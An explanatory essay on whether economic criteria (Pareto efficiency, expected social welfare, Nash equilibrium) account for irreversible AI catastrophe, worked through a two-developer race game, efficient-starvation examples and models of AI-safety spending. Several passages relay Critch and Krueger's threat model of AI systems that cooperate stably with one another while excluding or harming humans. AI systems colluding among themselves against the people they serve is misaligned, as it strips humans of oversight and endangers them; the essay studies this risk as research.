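# Economic efficiency criteria and the avoidance of irreversible catastrophe from AI

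## What efficiency, expected welfare and equilibrium measure

Economics, game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning all study what happens when several decision-makers act at once, each with its own aims. (Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error alongside one another.) Researchers in these fields mostly judge an outcome in one of three ways. They ask whether it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. They add up everyone's expected utility. Or they ask whether it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

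AI developers now build systems that act on behalf of a person, firm or state, which economists would call the system's principal. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control over it and rivals will want to copy it. Multi-principal alignment is the problem of making AI systems act well when they serve several principals whose interests differ. Aligning each system with its own principal does not solve this problem, because agents loyal to different actors can still end up in conflict if the actors' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

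Do the fields that study many interacting agents already cover the risk of irreversible catastrophe, given what they optimise? An irreversible catastrophe is a very large loss after which the earlier options cannot be recovered, with human extinction as the extreme case. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a position paper, comes close to saying that they do. It presents hidden information and misaligned goals in AI agents as structurally the same as "agency loss" in economics, which is what a principal loses when the agent knows more and wants something else. It urges AI researchers to use the tools that social scientists already have.

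In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness against extinction-level risk, because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, in which he includes mechanism design (choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players produce a wanted outcome). He calls the scores entirely subjective. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that once AI systems reliably serve their users, existing firms, markets and democracies offer a default way of handling the remaining problems. Researchers therefore don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of economics, and much of their disagreement depends on exactly what the standard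 criteria measure.

### Pareto efficiency and the first welfare theorem

One outcome Pareto dominates another if everyone does at least as well in it and someone does strictly better. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available outcome dominates it. The test is attractive because it doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but for the same reason, very different outcomes can all be efficient. An economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient, since any transfer would hurt the owner.

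When outcomes are uncertain, analysts usually apply the efficiency test to expected utilities, before the outcome is known. A gamble can therefore be efficient even if one possible outcome is dreadful for everyone involved. Efficiency also depends on which people the analyst counts, and losses to anyone left out, however large, don't affect the result.

The first welfare theorem, as stated in *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), holds that every competitive equilibrium of an economy with complete markets and locally nonsatiated agents is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases at which supply meets demand and everyone has bought the best bundle they can afford. "Locally nonsatiated" means that, however much a person has, they would prefer some slightly different bundle. "Complete markets" means that everything people care about has a price, including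 goods delivered only if some event occurs. The theorem also requires that agents take prices as given, so that nobody is big enough to move them, and that there are no unpriced externalities (an externality is a harm or benefit to someone who has no part in the decision).

To prove this, suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The better-off person's new bundle must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought it already. By nonsatiation, everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. In total, then, the alternative costs more at the going prices than the old allocation did. But profit-maximising firms already maximise the value of what the economy supplies at those prices, so the alternative is not feasible.

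Every step depends on the conditions of the first welfare theorem. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that with incomplete markets or imperfect information, a competitive equilibrium is generally not efficient, even compared with what a government with the same limited information could achieve. Perrier adds a condition that textbooks leave unstated, which is that there is a fixed set of beings whose welfare counts and each of them makes their own choices. An AI delegate violates the second part of this condition because its objective can differ from its principal's welfare, and anyone assessing efficiency has to count that difference as a loss.

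The theorem assumes that firms take prices as given and that markets price the harm they do to others. Frontier AI development meets neither condition well. It has only a handful of developers, and no market charges a developer whose haste endangers others. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that competition among them is efficient, let alone safe.

### Expected social welfare

Expected social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities in each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability:

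W = Σₛ p(s) × [u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)]

Here s is a possible outcome, p(s) is its probability, and uᵢ(s) is person i's utility in it. A more general version multiplies each person's utility by a weight. If all the weights are positive, whatever maximises W is also Pareto efficient, since any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise W. But an efficient outcome need not maximise W, and many have a low total.

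The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. The weights are positive if society also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the other. Setting the sizes of the weights requires a way of comparing utility between people, which the theorem does not provide. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

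Expected welfare, W, counts a possible disaster by multiplying its probability by the utility that would be lost. A 2% chance of losing 100 units of utility lowers W by 2, the same as a certain loss of 2. A person's fear of ruin belongs in the utility numbers. Once the analyst has chosen those numbers, W has no further term for a loss being enormous, irreversible or shared by everyone.

### Nash equilibrium and what an existence theorem asserts

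Nash equilibrium is a different sort of criterion because it concerns stability, regardless of whether anyone is well off. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives the players a total of 2, compared with 6 if they both cooperate. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who wants agents "to reach equilibrium" has chosen the smaller total without saying so.

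John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium without randomising. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. For any fixed pair of choices, the loser would have done better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

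An existence theorem of this kind proves that a game has at least one equilibrium, but not how many it has, how good they are or whether the players will reach one. In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about opera and football. The game has three equilibria, with payoffs of 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and two thirds each. If an algorithm "converged to a Nash equilibrium" in this game, a player's payoff could therefore be as high as 2 or as low as 0.67.

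Learning programs often do not find a Nash equilibrium. The usual methods can guarantee vanishing regret, meaning that in hindsight no single fixed action would have done noticeably better on average. When every learner achieves this, the long-run pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one action.

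The word "safety" can be misleading in this literature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats five aims for multi-agent learning that Yoav Shoham and colleagues drew up in 2007: convergence, rational play against opponents who do not change, reaching equilibrium, safety, and social welfare. Safety there means that a player is guaranteed a payoff of at least the Nash value. Critch and Krueger, by contrast, called for research on "human-compatible equilibria", in which the dynamics of the interaction are guaranteed not to destroy or replace the human participants, a guarantee that the standard definition of equilibrium does not include.

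### Rare losses and permanent ones

Tail risk is the part of a probability distribution made up of rare and extreme losses. Irreversibility means that the options available before a loss don't come back. Discussions of AI often treat the two together, but either can occur without the other. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices, was a tail event, but prices recovered most of their losses within the hour. Pumping dry an aquifer that takes millennia to refill is irreversible on a human timescale, but it is gradual and predictable, so it isn't a tail event.

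The difference matters most when people take the same risk repeatedly. Later gains can make up for a recoverable loss, but a permanent loss ends the series, so the chance of having escaped it can only shrink with each repetition. Critch gives the example of an AI-related operation repeated a million times, a modest number for a world of billions of people. To be even 55% sure that none of the repetitions causes a disaster, we must be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't.

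### The two-developer game

A small game illustrates these definitions. Games with two players and two actions each are common in this area. For example, the benchmark *GT-HarmBench* (2026) maps risks from a public repository of AI hazards onto a basic set of them. In the two-developer game, two firms each choose caution or speed in every round. If both are cautious, each earns 10. If one is fast and the other cautious, the fast one earns 16 and the cautious one 4. If both are fast, each earns 9 in version A, where their advantages largely cancel out, and 13 in version B, where speed creates more value.

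The chance of ruin for everyone is zero if both players are cautious, 1% if one is fast, and 2% if both are fast. If ruin occurs, each player loses 100 instead of receiving the round's earnings. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of any real risk.

Each expected payoff is the chance of no ruin times the ordinary payoff, minus the chance of ruin times 100. A lone fast developer expects 0.99 × 16 − 0.01 × 100 = 14.84, and its cautious rival expects 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 100 = 2.96. If both developers are fast, each expects 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 6.82 in version A and 0.98 × 13 − 0.02 × 100 = 10.74 in version B.

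| Choices | Payoffs without ruin | Chance of ruin | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 10 and 10 | 0 | 10 and 10 |
| One fast, one cautious | 16 and 4 | 1% | 14.84 and 2.96 |
| Both fast, version A | 9 and 9 | 2% | 6.82 and 6.82 |
| Both fast, version B | 13 and 13 | 2% | 10.74 and 10.74 |

If its rival is cautious, a developer's expected payoff is 14.84 from speed and 10 from caution. If the rival is fast, it is 6.82 or 10.74 from speed, depending on the version, and 2.96 from caution. Speed is better in every case, so joint speed is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so learning programs trained on these expected payoffs would also converge to it if their regret vanished.

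The equilibrium in version A is Pareto inefficient because both developers would do better under joint caution. Its total is 13.64, well below the 20 that joint caution would give. Version A also meets the formal conditions for a social dilemma that Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, adopts from earlier work. Players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to cooperating alone, and to an equal chance of exploiting or being exploited. They must also have a motive to defect, either greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) or fear (the loss from being exploited instead of defecting too). Both are present in version A, where greed is 14.84 − 10 = 4.84 and fear is 6.82 − 2.96 = 3.86. Version A is an example of the cooperation failures that concern Clifton, which he describes as "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies".

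Version B fails the first of these conditions because each player now gets more when both move fast than when both are cautious. It is therefore no longer a trap, but the 2% risk remains.

| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Both fast | Both fast |
| Pareto efficient | Everything except both fast | Everything except both cautious |
| Highest expected total | Both cautious (20) | Both fast (21.48) |
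| Best payoff for the worse-off player | Both cautious (10) | Both fast (10.74) |
| Choice with the best guaranteed expected payoff | Speed (6.82) | Speed (10.74) |
| Chance of surviving 50 rounds of joint speed | About 36% | About 36% |

In version B all the criteria favour speed. Joint caution is Pareto-inefficient, so a regulator who moved both firms from speed to caution would make both worse off. Even "safety" in the survey's sense favours speed, since a fast developer can expect at least 10.74 whatever its rival does, while a cautious one can be sure of an expected 2.96 only.

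Yet the chance of surviving 50 rounds of joint speed is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and ruin becomes more likely than not by the 35th round. A developer cannot eliminate the risk by being careful alone. With one fast rival, the chance of surviving 50 rounds is still only about 61%, compared with 100% under joint caution.

In version B, joint speed is better for the two players than joint caution only if ruin is a loss of less than 137 to each of them. The example uses 100, so a somewhat higher figure would reverse the result. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the two firms and the value of the future rounds that ruin would cancel. Much of the dispute is about whether these omissions are a fault in the criteria or in how someone chose the numbers.

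Some AI safety researchers hold that efficiency, expected welfare and equilibrium contain no separate term for survival, so a field can do well by all three while the danger grows. Defenders of standard economics answer that extinction is an enormous harm, borne largely by people outside the field, and that reckless speed is inefficient by the ordinary criteria once that harm is properly counted. Others would keep those criteria for everyday choices and add a separate rule against catastrophe, such as a limit on the probability of ruin that applies however large the profit. Some theorists argue that existing worst-case tools already fill part of the gap. The price of anarchy compares the best achievable total welfare with the total in the worst equilibrium, and robust mechanism design produces rules meant to work even when the designer knows little about the players.

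## The case that these criteria do not speak of catastrophe

A society can be Pareto efficient while some of its members die because they lack things that others could spare. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen observed that if preventing the burning of Rome would have made Nero feel worse off, then letting him burn the city was Pareto efficient. An economy can be Pareto efficient and still, in Sen's words, be "perfectly disgusting". Similar objections apply to equilibrium, to welfare within a limited group, and to averages that an analyst takes one decision at a time.

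### Efficient starvation

Sen's remark concerns a definition and leaves open whether ordinary markets would ever produce such an outcome. The textbook theory of competitive markets seems to rule it out. Coles and Hammond (1993) explain in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* ("Walrasian" means competitive) that the standard theorems assume everyone could survive without trading. Nobody has to trade, so nobody can end up worse off through trade, and everyone survives in equilibrium too. But very few people could live for long on what they own and make themselves, so Coles and Hammond work out what happens without this assumption.

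In their main example, a large number of farmers grow the same crop. Each farmer can work up to a fixed limit, needs a minimum amount of food to live, and otherwise just wants more food. Growing a unit of food takes fixed amounts of land and labour, and neither can replace the other. The farmers differ only in how much land they own, and some own none.

These invented numbers fit one of the cases in the paper. Suppose that fifty of 100 farmers own 3.2 acres each and the other fifty own no land. A unit of food takes one acre and one month of work, each farmer can work two months a season, and each needs one unit of food to survive.

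1. The 160 acres yield at most 160 units of food, well above the 100 units that would keep everyone alive.
2. Farming all the land takes 160 months of work, but 100 living farmers could supply 200. Competition for jobs therefore pushes wages down.
3. Wages stop falling at half a unit of food per month. Below that, a landless farmer would starve even in full-time work, and the dead supply no labour.
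4. At that wage, the land employs 80 farmers full time. The 50 landowners all work, and so do 30 of the landless, who earn exactly enough to live. The other 20 find no work and starve.
5. An acre earns its owner half a unit in rent, so each landowner gets 1 unit in wages and 1.6 in rent. The landowners eat 130 units and the surviving workers 30, which uses up the harvest. Every market clears.

This outcome is Pareto efficient. The farmers already use all the land, so extra workers would not grow more food, and feeding the 20 would mean taking food from someone else. If each landowner gave up 0.4 units, everyone would live and the landowners would still have 2.2 units each, more than twice what they need. But they would have less than before, so the transfer isn't a Pareto improvement.

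The example needs a slightly weaker notion of equilibrium than usual. Normally everyone gets the best option they can afford, but here the starving farmers want to work at the going wage and can't find anyone to hire them. Coles and Hammond allow this only for people exactly on the margin of survival. They also assume that people who are going to die still prefer more food to less in the meantime, which they describe as crucial to both the existence of equilibrium and its efficiency. In a more general model, where people's needs vary, they recover the usual theorems under assumptions they call "not very stringent".

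They conclude that deaths of this kind are not a market failure in the normal sense, so removing monopolies and pricing externalities would not prevent them. In the example, redistributing land or using an income tax to fund an equal payment to each person would save everyone whenever enough food exists. Subsidising food would not save anyone.

Pareto efficiency is therefore incomplete. It identifies waste, and an outcome with mass death may be no more wasteful than one without it. It does rule out certain extinction when an available alternative would leave everyone alive and better off, because that alternative Pareto dominates. The catastrophic outcomes that can pass the test are deaths from which somebody else gains, and gambles like joint speed in version B, where both developers accept a small chance of ruin for a higher expected payoff.

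The starvation objection is much weaker against expected social welfare, because an analyst who puts a high value on staying alive will find that 20 lives outweigh 20 units of the landowners' food.

### Bad equilibria beside good ones

Coles and Hammond prove, in part, that an equilibrium exists, and in their example that equilibrium is a famine. Nash's theorem also guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it may be bad for everyone. When the same players meet repeatedly, there are usually vastly more equilibria.

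Game theorists describe this with a group of results known as the folk theorem. Any combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve between them is the outcome of some equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to and the players care enough about the future.

In Version A of the two-developer game, for example, suppose for now that ruin lowers each developer's payoff by 100 but doesn't end the game. A developer can always secure 6.82 per round by choosing speed, and joint caution gives it 10. Joint caution can therefore be an equilibrium in which each developer stays cautious as long as the other does, and responds to any breach by choosing speed for ever.

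Let δ be the weight that a developer puts on each round relative to the one before it. A developer who breaks the arrangement gets 14.84 once and 6.82 from then on. It does better to stay cautious if

10 ≥ (1 − δ) × 14.84 + δ × 6.82,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.60. A moderately patient developer meets this condition.

But joint speed in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ. Developers who are patient enough could also settle on caution once every ten rounds, for an average payoff of 7.14 each. Their chance of surviving 50 rounds would be about 40%, compared with 36% if they were never cautious and 100% if they always were. The theorem gives no reason to expect the safest of these patterns. In games with harsher punishments, threats can even sustain a pattern that is worse for every player than any equilibrium of a single round.

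Version B is less forgiving. Each developer can secure 10.74 by choosing speed, so no equilibrium can give both of them just 10, and no amount of patience makes permanent joint caution stable. (This can change if ruin also cancels later rounds and the developers value those rounds.)

Few game theorists would claim that an outcome is good because it is an equilibrium. They use the concept mainly to predict behaviour, and the objection applies when a researcher treats convergence to an equilibrium as a success in itself. People who work on cooperation between AI systems know about the problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues for solving problems of cooperation early, partly because widespread deployment could otherwise "lock in sub-optimal equilibria".

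In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger raise the further difficulty that the standard definition assumes a fixed list of players. In their example, Alice, a business owner, writes a blog to attract clients. To keep up with competitors in search rankings, she hires a firm to choose the layout, then the headlines, and finally to write every post. The firm now does the blogging in her place, so the players have changed, not just Alice's strategy.

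To study this, Critch and Krueger borrow the idea of a program equilibrium from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace its own after reading the other's. Critch and Krueger ask when a human could take the place of one of the programs. A human may be too slow or make worse decisions, and the other player cannot read a human's mind as it can read a program. They hope to find human-compatible equilibria, in which nobody would have much reason to replace the human with a machine.

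Critch and Krueger warn that the research they propose on such equilibria might help someone build populations of AI systems that "interact very stably with one another, but poorly with humans". A stable equilibrium among the AI systems would then be part of the danger, because it would be hard to disturb.

### People outside the game

Suppose that ten outsiders live alongside the two developers in version B but make no choices. Each receives 10 per round if there is no ruin and loses 100 if there is. Under joint speed, each outsider's expected payoff is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8.

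| Choices in version B | Each developer | Each outsider | Total for all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 10 and 10 | 10 | 120 |
| One fast, one cautious | 14.84 and 2.96 | 8.9 | 106.8 |
| Both fast | 10.74 and 10.74 | 7.8 | 99.48 |

When the developers choose speed together, they gain a total of 1.48 and the outsiders lose 22. Without compensation, joint speed is still Pareto efficient, because every alternative leaves at least one developer worse off. Joint caution was inefficient when only the developers counted, but it becomes efficient when all twelve people are included. Having one fast developer was already efficient, so the Pareto test no longer rules out any outcome.

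Expected social welfare is higher under joint caution even with one outsider instead of ten, at 30 compared with 29.28 under joint speed. The argument is therefore a strong objection to applying either criterion to the players alone, and it shows that efficiency is incomplete even when the analyst includes everyone. It is not an objection to using expected welfare for the whole population.

Critch thinks harm to outsiders is the most likely route to extinction. In a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he compares it with pollution. When Alice drives to work, her car's exhaust does more harm than her arriving on time does good, but the harm is spread so thinly that she barely feels her own share. He adds that many changes to the Earth would kill humans without damaging machines, so an economy of machines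 could keep running while harming people it no longer needed. All of humanity would then be in the position of the ten outsiders.

The idea of an externality comes from economics, so economists have hardly overlooked the problem. But researchers leave it out when they model several agents and ask only how well those agents do. Cooperative AI, a research field that Dafoe and colleagues helped to define, is open to this criticism, since they describe its purpose as helping people and machines to improve their joint welfare. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper led to a $15 million foundation for such work.

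Dafoe and colleagues regard the goal as well defined "for any given situation and set of agents", so much depends on which agents are included. They also take the agents' basic preferences as given and leave aligning each machine with its owner to other researchers.

They concede that better cooperation can harm people outside the group. Online black markets and their reputation systems help criminals work together, bidders in an auction can collude, and pricing algorithms may keep prices high without explicit agreement between firms.

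Dafoe and colleagues respond to the worry about outsiders by hypothesizing that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off on balance. They argue that cooperation directly helps those who take part, while harm to others is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. They expect improvements in coercion to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. They also point to the increasing size of cooperative groups in biological and cultural evolution.

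The hypothesis is plausible for ordinary harms, but it is a claim about what tends to happen on balance, which could be true even if there were a small risk of disaster. The argument about coercion is weakest where the stakes are highest. Dafoe and colleagues say it works best when coercion only moves wealth around. For destructive abilities they rely on deterrence, citing the fact that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction. A few decades without nuclear war suggest that a typical year will pass safely, but they are weak evidence against a risk of, for example, 0.5% a year.

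### Many small risks

Critch's calculation about a million operations shows how small risks accumulate. Let q be the probability that each operation is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. The probability that all of them are safe is then q raised to the millionth power. For this to equal 0.55, q must be about 0.9999994, a risk of roughly 6 in 10 million per operation. If the risk were one in a million, the probability that all the operations are safe would be only 37%.

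The operations don't all have to be equally safe, because the requirement applies to their average on a logarithmic scale. One operation with a 1% risk uses up as much of the allowance as about 17,000 typical ones. Critch applies similar reasoning to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. To keep the total below 100 units, a million operations can cause at most 0.0001 units each on average. (His post gives 0.00001, which looks like a slip.)

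Testing can't easily establish safety at this level. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times if it has gone well 1,000 times under controlled conditions. By a common statistical rule of thumb, 1,000 trials without a failure justify 95% confidence that the risk is below about 0.3% per operation. That limit is 5,000 times higher than the target of 6 in 10 million. Confirming the target would take about five million trials without a failure, all under the same conditions.

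The requirement is less severe if the operations either all succeed or all fail. If a million copies of a program either all contain a fatal flaw or all lack it, someone who is 55% sure that one copy is safe can be 55% sure that all of them are. Real AI systems are probably somewhere between this case and one where each copy fails independently, since copies share their flaws but run in different circumstances.

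Critch offers the calculation as a reason to study the basic building blocks of agents and their decisions, not as a criticism of welfare economics. It becomes an objection to the standard criteria only when an analyst applies them to one decision at a time. For example, a regulator who reviews version B at the start of every round would approve speed each time, because the developers expect 10.74 from joint speed and 10 from joint caution. After fifty approvals that each look reasonable, the chance of survival is 36%.

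The mistake is to evaluate each round separately. Suppose that ruin ends the game and the regulator adds up the expected payoffs from all 50 rounds in advance. Each developer then expects a total of about 341 from joint speed and 500 from joint caution. The same expected-value method now favours caution, with the same payoffs and probabilities. The argument therefore identifies a common and serious misuse of averages, since companies and governments do tend to assess products and projects individually, but it doesn't prove that expected welfare cannot reflect accumulated risk.

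### Goals and measurements

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger take human survival as their goal, partly because people can agree on it. They note that people debate a great deal what it would mean to align an AI system with all of humanity, but that nearly everyone thinks an unsurvivable world would be bad. One of their objectives is to make it easier for companies and states to share control of powerful systems, so that rivals have less reason to race. They also want several groups to oversee each system, since a single group might accept some risk of extinction to advance a political agenda. They admit that joint oversight can also fail, for instance through collusion or groupthink.

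Cooperative AI is closer to addressing catastrophe than its stated goal suggests. Dafoe and colleagues include nuclear war and pandemics among the problems that better cooperation could help solve, and they count avoiding joint losses as a form of cooperation. But survival has no special status in their framework, and its weight depends on the agents' preferences.

Researchers tend to choose measures that follow the goal of joint welfare. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tests language models on a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players must choose between military conquest and the welfare of their own populations. It defines the ability to cooperate as the ability to attain high social welfare. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which studies cases where several people each delegate to an AI agent, concentrates on the average of everyone's utility. It describes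 this as a good starting place, with finer points that are open to debate. None of the five aims in the 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for economics concerns the probability of a disaster.

Averages like these include a rare loss only in proportion to its probability. One alternative is RMIX, a method Wei Qiu and colleagues published in 2021, which trains cooperating agents on the average of their worst outcomes. But a measure of the worst outcomes doesn't help if the simulated world contains no event that could ruin everyone, or if the score covers only the agents being trained. The choice of environment can therefore matter as much as the choice of metric.

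Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score and computational social choice a high one. These scores are one researcher's judgement from 2020, before companies deployed language-model agents on a large scale, and his reasons concern how people will use the research rather than the criteria themselves. In multi-agent learning, he sees the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines. But he fears the same work could help machines cooperate while excluding humans.

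Critch rates computational social choice highly because he expects the public to demand that AI remain under society's control, and because governments find it hard to impose a rule until someone has shown that companies could comply with it. Researchers in that field also rely heavily on Pareto efficiency and social welfare, so his scores are weak evidence that these criteria make a field unhelpful.

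## The case that standard economics already condemns catastrophe

Defenders of standard economics can grant most of these complaints and answer that they describe careless uses of good criteria. In their view, an analyst who leaves out the harm of extinction has misapplied the criteria. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sees "huge externalities" in the work of AI laboratories and calls the outcome without intervention "almost certainly Pareto inefficient". If he is right, economists need better numbers and policies rather than a new criterion.

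### The rounds that ruin would cancel

In version B of the two-developer game, caution beat speed when the analyst counted 50 rounds together. If the developers instead play indefinitely, ruin ends the game, and they discount later rounds by δ as before, permanent joint caution is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ), or 1,000 when δ is 0.99.

Call the value of permanent joint speed V. With probability 0.98 a developer earns 13 and faces the same prospect again in the next round. With probability 0.02 it loses 100 and play stops. So

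V = 0.98 × (13 + δV) − 0.02 × 100 = 10.74 + 0.98δV,

which gives V = 10.74/(1 − 0.98δ), or about 360 when δ is 0.99. Caution is worth more whenever δ exceeds about 0.79. If a round lasts a year, a developer would have to discount the future by about 27% a year before it preferred permanent speed. Governments use far lower rates when they assess public projects.

The longer horizon also changes what each developer wants to do, given what its rival does.

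| Permanent choices in version B, δ = 0.99 | Value to each developer |
|---|---|
| Both cautious | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| One fast, one cautious | 746 and 149 |
| Both fast | 360 and 360 |

A developer whose rival is always cautious now does better by being cautious too, even without a threat of retaliation. Even one fast round followed by permanent caution is worth only 995, because the 1% risk endangers a future worth 1,000. Caution is the better response to a cautious rival when δ is above about 0.98. Against a rival that is always fast, however, being fast is still better (360 compared with 149). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the players' expectations of each other determine which they reach.

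The Pareto criterion now ranks permanent joint caution above permanent joint speed. Both developers prefer caution, and so do the ten outsiders from the earlier example, who each get 1,000 from it and about 262 from speed.

### What outsiders could pay for caution

Developers may be less patient than this if they are short of cash or their managers expect to leave before anything goes wrong. Suppose the developers care only about the current round. They then gain 1.48 more in total if they all move fast than if they are all cautious, while the ten outsiders lose 22.

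If payments can move utility between people without loss, the outsiders could offer each developer 1 unit of utility in return for joint caution. Each developer would end up with 11 instead of 10.74, and each outsider with 9.8 instead of 7.8. Everyone gains, so joint speed is Pareto inefficient when such transfers are available.

Without an enforceable agreement, a payment of 1 would not be enough to change behaviour, because a developer could get 14.84 by going fast while its rival stayed cautious. But the outsiders could offer each developer slightly more than 7.78 to be cautious, whatever its rival does. This would more than cover the difference between the 10.74 a developer gets from matching a fast rival and the 2.96 it gets from staying cautious. Caution would then be the better choice for each developer in every case. The two payments would cost each outsider about 1.56 and leave each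 with 8.44, which is still more than 7.8.

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will get rid of such inefficiencies, whoever starts with the legal right. If the law entitled the outsiders to safety, the developers would have to offer them 22 for permission to take a risk worth 1.48, so they would choose caution. A different law would change who pays, but the developers would still choose caution.

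The bargain is hard to reach with billions of outsiders. Even among ten, any eight gain enough from caution to fund both payments, so each would like to be one of the two who contribute nothing. Among billions, hardly anyone's contribution makes a difference. Paying developers for caution would also give other firms a reason to become developers and ask for the same payment. Future people, who have the most to lose, cannot pay at all.

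Enforcement is another problem, partly because courts can't award damages after extinction. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI agreements would be harder to sustain than those on nuclear weapons, because outsiders can't easily verify compliance and the same systems serve civilian and military purposes.

Some losses may have no price. In a companion paper on the second welfare theorem, which concerns when markets and transfers can achieve a chosen efficient outcome, Perrier defines a right as non-fungible if no amount of goods would exactly compensate for a change in it. People accept extra pay for slightly dangerous jobs, but few would name a price for certain death. Compensation therefore makes more sense for a 2% risk than for a 50% one.

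These obstacles weaken the claim that joint speed is Pareto inefficient, because the definition refers to *available* alternatives, and an outcome that requires a transfer nobody can arrange arguably isn't available. Economists usually reply that a government can replace the bargain with a tax. Ruin would mean a loss of 110 for each of ten outsiders, and each fast developer adds 1 percentage point to its probability, so the developer's expected harm to them is 11. With a tax of 11 on speed, a developer with a cautious rival would get 3.84 from speed and 10 from caution. With a fast rival, it would get −0.26 from speed and 2.96 from caution, so caution would be better in both cases. But the government would need to know the probability of ruin and have authority over every developer.

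### How much survival is worth

Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. The person maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV,

where y is income, x is spending on safety, p(x) is the remaining risk, V is the utility of life after the danger, and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption.

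Rearranging this condition gives a rule of thumb for the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The ratio should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times average annual consumption. If the risk is 1% and falls by 0.01% for every 1% of extra spending, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

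In the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's entire GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP each year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. This baseline assumes a selfish person who places no value on future generations.

| Change to Jones's baseline | Optimal spending (% of GDP a year) |
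|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as the present population, also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, optimal spending was zero because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than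 anything we're spending now".

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and there may not be enough useful safety research to spend it on. The value of a life is also uncertain, because economists infer it mainly from decisions about small risks and it may not hold for large ones. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a 10% risk the figure would be $1 million, which most people don't have.

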